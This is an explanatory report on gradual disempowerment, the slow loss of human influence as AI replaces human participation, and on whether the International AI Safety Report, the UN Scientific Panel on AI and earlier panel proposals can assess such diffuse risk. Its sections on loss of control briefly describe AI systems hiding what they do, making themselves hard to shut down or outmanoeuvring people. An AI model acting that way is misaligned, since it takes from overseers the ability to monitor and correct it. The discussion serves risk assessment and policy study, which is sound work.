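# The International AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Risk of Gradual Disempowerment

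## What gradual disempowerment is and what a scientific assessment body does

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human participation that kept these systems responsive to people. A scientific assessment body is a group of experts with an official mandate to review existing research for governments at regular intervals. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988.

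Two such bodies now work on AI. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and has appeared in two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its first report in July 2026. Commentators often compare both with the IPCC. Unlike many of the dangers that people associate with AI, such as a cyberattack or a system that escapes control, gradual disempowerment would not happen suddenly. It is far from obvious that experts who summarise published evidence could reach firm findings about it in time to matter.

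### Structural risk

The idea that a technology can do harm without being misused or malfunctioning entered the AI debate some years before the term "gradual disempowerment". In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common practice of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as making deepfakes for political disruption. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies at that step, such as guidelines for users, restrictions on dangerous tools and more careful engineers.

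Structural risk, by contrast, arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished it from misuse and accident risk by asking whether one person's better behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. If so, the misuse or accident view is adequate. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same whatever any one person did. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example was the European railway system before 1914. Its interlocking timetables worked as intended, but they required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one prominent (and still contested) reading helped to bring on a war that few had sought.

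AI may alter the structure around it. For example, if better data processing let one nuclear power track another's hidden missiles, both would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structures also shape AI. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive system would have made the car look bad beside its competitors.

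The Uber case also shows a weakness in the category, since the crash was plainly an accident too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a class of risks defined by structural causes being "especially important" would have vague boundaries. It seems best to treat structure as a set of causes that may contribute to many harms, and to reserve "structural risk" for cases where those causes are the main ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included labour displacement among their examples but did not discuss it in much depth.

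### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence as firms, governments and individuals adopt steadily better AI systems in the ordinary way. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people after a jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal.

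Kulveit and colleagues started from the premise that large institutions are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. They did not claim that this alignment is complete or just. People maintain it partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from institutions' dependence on people. Institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people beyond a certain point. Kulveit and colleagues considered this dependence more important than the explicit means, and harder to notice because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

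In the economy, this dependence is visible in consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and in payment for labour, which has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs their willing compliance, since no government can collect taxes or keep order by constant coercion. Even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues drew here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to this reliance on people. A state that wants a productive workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights.

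The argument is more speculative for culture. Ideas and practices have so far spread only through people, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail in competition with others. This roughly limited how harmful an idea could become and still survive.

AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, but AI may come to compete with people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including those to which displaced workers would otherwise have moved. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and is subject to payroll taxes and labour law. People may speed the change if they stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon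 have. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, and rulers have a further reason to prefer AI officials and AI police, which do not form independent power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. In private life, AI companions offer more patience than most people can.

"Rentier states" offer some evidence of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens' money. Political scientists use the term for countries that live on oil revenue or other external rents instead of taxing their population. Such states tend to be more autonomous from their citizens, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expected a state funded by taxes on AI profits to move in the same direction. This comparison is the closest their argument comes to direct evidence, but it is only partial. An oil state still depends on human soldiers and clerks, so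 the comparison might understate what would happen if a state no longer needed them. It might also be misleading, because many oil states never had strong representative institutions to lose.

Finally, losses in one domain would worsen losses in the others. Institutions can check one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that they can influence one another harmfully as readily as helpfully, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. If the economy stops rewarding human work, voters can have the state redistribute the proceeds, but this may move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who live on state transfers no longer fund the state, so redistribution protects their income but weakens their leverage over the state and gives the state economic leverage over them. All of this could happen without any AI system wanting it. Companies already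 lobby against rules that would cut their future profits, and states already race one another in AI research.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues argued that the process could plausibly end in human extinction. They also argued that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to stop it, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

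The milder outcome is harder to notice early, because GDP would grow and crime might fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues included, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before full automation is reached. Someone tracking wages would initially see them rise while displacement was already under way.

Several premises of the gradual disempowerment argument are disputed. One is that AI will keep improving without a long interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies this assumption as common to them. Other disputed premises are that AI will replace human work instead of complementing it, that institutions serve people mainly because they need people and less because of law or moral conviction, that people will fail to notice and coordinate in time, and that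 the loss of human influence will be irreversible. Human influence is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues conceded that many institutions have no outside reference point for gauging it.

Someone who rejects half of these premises can still accept the following description of the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as a multi-agent and non-linear risk that no single agent brings about in one defining event. It also places much of the work of managing the risk "downstream", in how societies absorb AI and provide for people. "Diffuse harm" is a convenient term for harm spread over many people and years, with no single event, victim or culprit.

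### Assessment bodies and the sources of their influence

The members of a scientific assessment body read the published research on a question, judge how well it supports each finding, agree on a wording and present the result to governments. They do no experiments and collect little or no data of their own. They report what is known and how confident they are in it, and sometimes what different policies would probably achieve, but they leave the choice of policy to governments. Governments take part more closely in some bodies than in others. The IPCC is unusual in that government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line.

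Scholars of science policy use the term "boundary organisation" for an institution that manages exchanges between researchers and officials. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a qualitative study of how the design of such committees affects their advice, covers both how scientists reach and present a consensus and how decision-makers come to accept it as authoritative or not.

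This division of labour limits assessors in two ways. They can only assess what researchers have already studied, so a little-studied danger will tend to get only a few cautious lines, however serious it might prove. They also cannot require anyone to do anything, so the effect of their work depends on whether readers choose to act on it.

Research on environmental assessments offers the most developed account of when readers do. David Cash and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to bring science to bear on policy are more likely to work when they strengthen three qualities at the same time:

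- Salience is relevance to a decision that the audience actually faces, at the time when it faces it.
- Credibility is scientific adequacy: whether the audience believes that the evidence and reasoning are sound.
- Legitimacy is fairness of process: whether the audience thinks that the assessors were unbiased and took its own interests and values into account.

Mitchell and his co-editors, in *Global environmental assessments* (2006), compared a range of assessments and likewise found these three qualities important in determining influence.

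All three depend partly on who is judging. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues described them as qualities that different audiences attribute to an assessment, so a report may be credible to atmospheric chemists but illegitimate to a government that had no part in writing it. They added that strengthening one quality can weaken another, and that institutions balance them through rules on who participates, how the problem is framed and what the assessment includes. Giving every region a seat may increase legitimacy but sacrifice some expertise. A very strict standard of evidence protects credibility but may also exclude the newest questions, which can be the ones officials most want answered.

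The framework rests on comparisons of cases, which can show that influential assessments tended to have these qualities but not how much of each is enough. The reasoning can also become circular, because it is easy to call an assessment salient after governments have acted on it. Still, the framework has proved reasonably adaptable. The study of the World Health Organization's committees applied a version of it to health, with "quality" and "relevance" in place of credibility and salience. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) reconsidered it in light of digital change and "post-truth" politics and tentatively concluded that it remained useful.

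### The issue-attention cycle

Salience is the quality most at the mercy of events, because an assessment that answers last year's worry has lost much of its audience. The political scientist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how such worries come and go. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public perception of most domestic crises in the United States follows a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than it follows real conditions. He was writing soon after the first Earth Day, as Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) pointed out, when concern for the environment had risen much faster than the environment itself had changed. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

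1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this point than they are later.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, usually after a dramatic series of events. People become frightened and at the same time confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm.
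4. Intense public interest gradually declines. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, others are simply bored, and by now a newer issue is entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

The last stage differs from the first because governments may have created agencies and programmes while interest was high, and Downs observed that these almost always persist. He concluded that a problem that has been through the cycle receives more attention on average than one the public has never discovered.

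Downs based the model on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested a version of it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when officials created, replaced or abolished a US federal agency. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had the sharpest, with two thirds of its changes in the 1970s. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. This figure needs some caution because "before" means only 1933 to 1939 for defence and international affairs, and housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, shows no clear rise. Reorganising agencies is also different from public concern, though Peters and Hogwood found that the busiest periods came during or just after a peak in concern. On balance, the evidence supports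 Downs on the most relevant point here, that institutions set up in a moment of alarm can outlast it.

A slow problem fits this cycle badly, because the public usually discovers a problem through a dramatic event, and gradual disempowerment might never produce one. Downs thought that the problems most likely to lose public attention share three traits, and two of them closely fit gradual disempowerment. The arrangements that cause the harm benefit a majority or a powerful minority, as cheap and capable AI services would, and the problem is not intrinsically exciting. The third trait, that only a minority suffers (usually under 15% of the population), would hold at most for the early years, when the losses fell on particular occupations. By the time most people felt the loss, they might have little power left to respond.

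Governments will therefore attend to such a problem for decades only if something other than a disaster keeps bringing it to their attention. A regular scientific report could do this, because it is published on a schedule whether or not anything has happened. It might also benefit from interest in other topics. Downs noted that aspects of a faded issue can become attached to whichever problem dominates at the time, and ministers who open the report to read about cyberattacks could also come across a chapter on slow harms. Neither effect is certain, since an annual report may become routine and readers can skip chapters.

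Three questions bear on whether an assessment body could help with gradual disempowerment or a similar harm. They apply to the AI bodies and to the older assessments of ozone, climate and biodiversity.

- Coverage: does the body's mandate include slow, structural harm, and do its reports actually treat it?
- Consensus: can its experts, and the governments behind them, agree on findings about harm that is diffuse and hard to attribute?
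- Attention: do its reports bring political attention back to the problem repeatedly, after the first alarm has faded?

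## Proposals for an international scientific panel on AI, 2018 to 2025

The idea of an IPCC for AI dates from 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit. Governments, technology executives and academics have since proposed at least half a dozen versions. They differ mainly in what the experts would assess and who would choose them, and these two choices largely determine whether a panel would examine slow, structural harm.

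### The French and Canadian plan

French President Emmanuel Macron proposed an International Panel on AI in March 2018, according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, an early argument for such a panel. That June, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called for an international study group that could become a "global point of reference" for AI research.

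In December 2018, the Prime Minister of Canada announced a broad mandate for the panel. It would write reports and assessments at the request of its members. Besides the technology itself, it would consider economic transformation, human rights, geopolitics, society and cultural diversity, and its possible themes included the future of work. Slow societal change was therefore formally in scope, but a panel that reports on request may never report on a harm that no member government asks about. The panel's mission was also to guide the "responsible adoption" of AI, which fits poorly with a risk that comes from adoption itself.

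The mandate did not specify who would appoint the experts. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) added a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts, but it also did not specify who would select the experts. That August, the *Nature* piece *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) urged the founders to protect the group from undue influence.

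The United States was the only G7 member that withheld its support. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a history of the project, attributes this to strained relations and to a French and Canadian wish to check the free-market American approach. The Trump administration eventually joined, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. But it wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change, and the panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported the new name some months before the United States became a founding member, so the founders probably changed the name to persuade the United States to join.

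Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020. The founding statement of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) promised research and practical projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, but contained no plan for regular assessments of the state of knowledge. GPAI thus kept part of the proposed panel's broad scope but dropped its name and the regular assessments that had made the IPCC a model.

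GPAI also worked badly. Brookings found that centres in Montréal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. The founders had attracted members by keeping financial contributions minimal, in kind or voluntary, and the unstable budget led to frequent staff turnover. Perhaps most seriously, the experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that they should only supply tools for carrying it out. GPAI produced few useful outputs. In July 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own AI work in a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

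### Two proposals from outside government

In May 2023 a group of researchers founded the International Panel on the Information Environment, a non-governmental organisation based in Zurich, without waiting for governments to agree on a panel. Its founders included Philip Howard, an Oxford scholar of online manipulation, and Sheldon Himelfarb, who ran an organisation that applied technology to peacebuilding. They modelled it on the IPCC, but no government appoints its experts or approves its findings. The panel reviews research on threats to the supply of reliable information, such as misinformation and the algorithmic manipulation of public opinion.

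The panel's subject is mostly slow and diffuse. It overlaps with the cultural part of the gradual disempowerment argument but largely excludes the economy and the state. Founding a panel without governments protects its independence, but it also leaves them with no particular reason to read its reports.

Technology executives made their proposal in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it is developing. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the design in more detail. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the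 head of the AI developer Anthropic.

Their panel would assess what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what risks to safety and security they pose. It would leave other questions "to different fora". Suleyman and Schmidt expected a panel that stayed out of policy and did no primary research to be cheap, impartial and free of the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Computer scientists and other researchers would run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats", but neither text specified who would choose them. This omission is significant because other governments might well have doubted that the panel was impartial, given that several signatories had made their careers in the AI industry and the panel was meant to protect corporate intellectual property.

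Slow societal change was outside this panel's scope, but one question Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to answer was which AI systems are in use, where and by whom. Regular answers would help anyone studying gradual disempowerment by showing how quickly organisations are handing work and decisions to AI.

### The plans of 2024 and 2025

By the summer of 2024, an interim edition of the Safety Report had been published and UN members were negotiating a separate panel. That July, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the two efforts should relate. Drawing on the workshop, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that no single institution could do everything governments wanted. Including more countries slows a report down, and covering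 more topics makes it less coherent. Relying only on peer-reviewed research, the most rigorous source, would leave out the latest information, which companies hold.

They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering a wide range of risks and benefits, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are in the IPCC. Independent academics would produce the other at least once a year and have full editorial control. This report would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. Under a formal agreement, the UN could request the yearly report as an input to its own.

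The second report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal one. The network of national AI safety institutes had the technical contacts but represented a small group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had long experience producing yearly expert reports but could not easily include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but depended largely on funding for individual projects. Pouget and colleagues added that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

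Whether the UN report covered slow societal change would depend on negotiations between governments. The topic would have a smaller place in the annual report. The interim Safety Report discussed systemic impacts, but it covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, so it left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect society on a large scale.

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Secretary-General had convened the body's 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations according to the United Nations. The report called for a panel of 30 to 50 experts serving in a personal capacity. Governments would nominate some candidates and others would nominate themselves, much as for the advisory body. The panel would issue an annual report on AI capabilities, opportunities,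 risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

This proposal came closest of all to covering gradual disempowerment. The advisory body's list of vulnerabilities included concentration of power, technological dependency, loss of human autonomy, declining trust in institutions and shifts in human relationships. Together these involve the economy, the state and culture, but the advisory body listed them separately, without describing how one might worsen another.

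The advisory body had also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. About 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways, including loss of human control. Structural concerns were therefore common among experts well beyond the AI safety community. The poll provides little evidence about gradual disempowerment itself, because it covered only the following 18 months.

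In April 2025, while a draft UN resolution was already circulating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) outlined a panel meant to combine independent experts with political control. The Secretary-General would propose 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government, and a council of 40 elected member states would approve them and, later, their annual report.

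Four working groups would supply the material. One would cover AI's impact on the economy and society, including systemic risks such as changes to the labour market. Another would cover AI capabilities and risks, including loss of control. Gradual disempowerment would fall within the scope of both groups, and each might leave it to the other. The General Assembly chose a different structure that August, when it created the UN Panel by resolution 79/325.

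### A narrow panel or a broad one

The main dispute among these proposals is between a small, fast, expert-run body on advanced AI and a slower UN body with a wide remit. Supporters of the narrow design point out that even a report limited to advanced AI is hard to keep current, and that each added topic gives governments more to disagree about. Experts who answer to no government can also discuss forecasts and scenarios, which Pouget and colleagues thought officials would easily politicise.

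The main argument for breadth is legitimacy. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Many governments worry more about missing out on AI's benefits than about its most advanced risks, and they may ignore a report that covers only those risks. Ireland's representative had already raised a version of this complaint about the interim Safety Report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative".

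For structural risk, the choice affects who writes the report and who can change it. A narrow panel of computer scientists would probably treat loss of human influence as a question about how AI systems behave, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that the danger would remain even if every system obeyed its designers. A broad panel can include economists, political scientists and sociologists. It also has far more to cover, including vaccines, irrigation and energy management, which would leave less space for slow harms.

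If governments approve the text, they also judge their own policies. A government that wants rapid AI adoption has little reason to endorse a finding that adoption weakens its citizens. A broad remit with editorial independence therefore looks best for this subject, and the UN advisory body recommended roughly that.

Pouget and colleagues had warned against such a design a month earlier. They thought a scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They discussed the precedent of the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. They thought it works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology. Their concern about legitimacy is serious for any subject,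 but dilution is less of a worry here because it mainly concerned the risks of advanced systems, and a wider remit would bring in more of the research relevant to slow societal harm.

### Objections to copying the IPCC

Some opponents of an IPCC for AI also object to the IPCC itself. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative". Comparing a new body to the IPCC can reduce support for it before it has assessed anything, as the renaming of the French and Canadian panel showed. Other objections are about AI itself, and even the UN advisory body, which cited the IPCC as a precedent, concluded against copying any existing model directly.

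An IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years, far longer than an account of AI capabilities would stay current. Most proposals from 2023 onwards therefore call for yearly reports or more frequent updates. Morse and colleagues also propose replacing the IPCC's consensus rule. Two thirds of the member states on their council could approve or amend the annual report, and any state that disagreed could add a footnote, so that one government could not delay publication. However, a finding that a third of the council rejected would carry less political weight. Speed matters somewhat less for a slow process such as gradual disempowerment, although figures on AI adoption also go out of date quickly.

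The second difficulty is that companies hold much of the best data. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness even before any law required it, and could meanwhile collect everything already public. Pouget and colleagues noted that commercial interests could bias what companies choose to share. They suggested that trusted intermediaries filter and anonymise sensitive information, perhaps backed by reporting requirements. These arrangements best suit test results from AI developers. Evidence of gradual disempowerment would come more from records showing which decisions people have stopped making, and banks, employers and ministries hold many of those records. The industry council that Morse and colleagues proposed might help a little, because it would include firms that deploy AI.

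The objection that applies most strongly to structural risk is that there is less settled science to assess. Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, supported a commission modelled on the IPCC but conceded that research on advanced AI was limited. Researchers also publish much of the important work outside peer review because the field moves fast. A panel could accept such sources after careful vetting, as the UN's biodiversity panel does. It could also report disagreement openly. Morse and colleagues wanted the annual report to include "all credible positions", and the UN advisory body wanted its panel to identify where more research was needed.

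Both replies are sensible, but neither helps much on questions few people have studied. On jobs, for example, the UN advisory body cited research, including work by the International Labour Organization, suggesting that AI would assist workers more than displace them "in the foreseeable future". This was a fair summary of the evidence available in 2024. But the gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens once AI can do nearly all cognitive work, and studies of 2023 systems could not establish what would happen then.

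## The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report most resembles the small, fast, expert-run design among those proposed for an AI panel. Independent experts write it about once a year. It covers only general-purpose AI, systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models. Governments comment on drafts but do not approve the text. In principle, this suits a subject as awkward for governments as the declining influence of their own citizens. In practice, the two full editions contain a good deal about jobs and individual judgement, little about the state, and almost nothing about how losses of human influence in different parts of society might reinforce one another.

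### Mandate and procedure

The countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government started the work. According to the official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the government also commissioned the 2026 edition, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, supplies the rest of the staff. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

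According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an expert advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

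Governments take part through the advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) stated that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative for the 2026 edition. The panel for the first edition included academics, such as China's nominee, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Kenya's, from the ministry responsible for the digital economy. Panel members give only technical feedback. The writers jointly have full discretion over the content, and the chair holds final responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

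A government that dislikes a finding can therefore object but cannot remove it. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments far more power over the wording. The disadvantage of the Safety Report's procedure is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them or of any individual contributor.

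The procedure also requires less agreement among the experts. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Where they disagree, the text describes the range of opinion instead of seeking wording that everyone accepts. This is useful for a contested subject like gradual disempowerment, which could enter the report as a minority view without anyone having to endorse it.

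### The editions and the evidence dilemma

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and drew on 96 experts. The team published two shorter "Key Updates" in late 2025. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the summit in India.

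The team introduced the updates because AI was advancing so quickly. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, the AI company OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front, in which he called one of the results a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear it in mind when reading the risk assessments. By October 2025 the team had concluded that AI was "advancing far too fast" for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article based on an interview with the chair.

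Both full editions are organised around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or even harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent harm from AI.

In the first edition, Bengio used the example of a sudden leap in AI capabilities to illustrate the risk of waiting, and described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Some risk frameworks prescribe particular safety measures once new evidence of a danger appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Both depend on there being a particular model that someone can test and, if necessary, hold back. Gradual disempowerment would come from thousands of separate decisions to adopt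 AI, most of them sensible on their own, so there would be no obvious release to stop.

The dilemma is different for slow harms. Evidence would accumulate steadily, but so would dependence on AI, and people might have less power to respond by the time the evidence was strong. Bengio and colleagues made a milder point about jobs. They expected evidence of labour market effects to emerge gradually and found that this makes it hard to tell when policymakers should respond. They did not consider that the ability to respond might decline.

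### The American position on the 2026 edition

The United States appears to have declined to back the second edition. The first edition's advisory panel had members from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 list contains the same countries except the United States. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a blog post by equitablefutures that is highly critical of the decision, relays press reports in which Bengio confirmed it. According to those reports, the US government had commented on earlier drafts, and its reasons for not supporting the final version were unclear.

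The decision had little visible effect on the work. Researchers at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stayed in the writing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, as they had for the first edition. OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer of the first edition, also reviewed it. No government approves the text, so the United States could withhold its name but not block publication or bargain over the wording.

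The main loss is legitimacy. The country where most of the leading AI companies are based no longer backs the findings, so other governments may find it easier to set them aside. The episode also supports using an independent procedure for a subject that governments might prefer to avoid. A panel that needed unanimous consent would have faced either a long negotiation or a weaker text.

### Changes in the risk chapter

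Both editions divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society rather than from the capabilities of one model. The category overlaps with structural risk, but structural risk is defined by the cause of the harm and systemic risk by where the harm appears. For example, the first edition classed copyright infringement as a systemic risk, even though particular companies may be clearly responsible for it.

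The systemic risks changed more between the editions than either of the other two categories.

| Topic | First edition (2025) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Own section | Own section |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section |
| Global divide in AI research | Own section | No section, though the labour section covers unequal adoption and gains between countries |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Own section | No section |
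| Environment | Own section | No section |
| Privacy | Own section | No section |
| Copyright | Own section | No section, though a passage on training data mentions it |

Judging by the page numbers in the tables of contents, systemic risks took up about 40% of the risk chapter in the first edition and about 23% in the second. The second edition also has no separate section on bias, which the first edition classed as a malfunction.

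Market concentration is the risk most relevant to gradual disempowerment. A few companies dominate general-purpose AI, and a society that depends on them may have less say over how its institutions work. However, the first edition focused more on the serious risk of technical failure than on this loss of influence. In its summary, Bengio gave the example of hospitals or banks that all rely on the same few AI systems, so that one fault could disrupt them simultaneously.

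The divide in AI research was more closely related to power. The first edition warned that much of the world could become more dependent on a few Western countries and China, partly because poorer countries have far less access to the computing power needed to develop AI. But that would be a loss of influence by some countries to others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about people in general losing influence, including the citizens of countries that lead in AI.

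Neither contents list has a heading on disempowerment, structural risk or concentration of power. The second edition's sections on loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy do not use the terms "gradual disempowerment" or "structural risk". The word "disempowerment" appears in its references, in the title of an article by the philosopher Leonard Dung that the report cites for the view that AI could plausibly cause human extinction. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews effects on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", although it has no section on the last of these.

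Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were members of the 2026 writing group, so the writers almost certainly knew of the argument. The report more likely does not name it because of the chosen scope and the amount of published evidence.

### Passive loss of control

The topic in the Safety Report closest to gradual disempowerment is "passive" loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the first edition, Bengio distinguished two forms. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them.

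Passive loss of control can occur because AI systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because people trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. The first edition linked this excessive trust to research on "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. It also noted that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose, which is very close to the competitive mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues described.

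Passive loss of control, however, is about whether people oversee AI systems, while gradual disempowerment is about whether institutions still depend on people and respond to them. A company's only employees could be a few executives who carefully supervise every AI system it uses. They would have kept control of the AI, but nobody else could influence the company through their work.

The first edition's section on loss of control is about ten pages long, but only one paragraph and part of a diagram explain the passive form. The section then turns to active scenarios on the grounds that people discuss them more often. Near the end, it adds that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study" and that researchers have described the paths from either form to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

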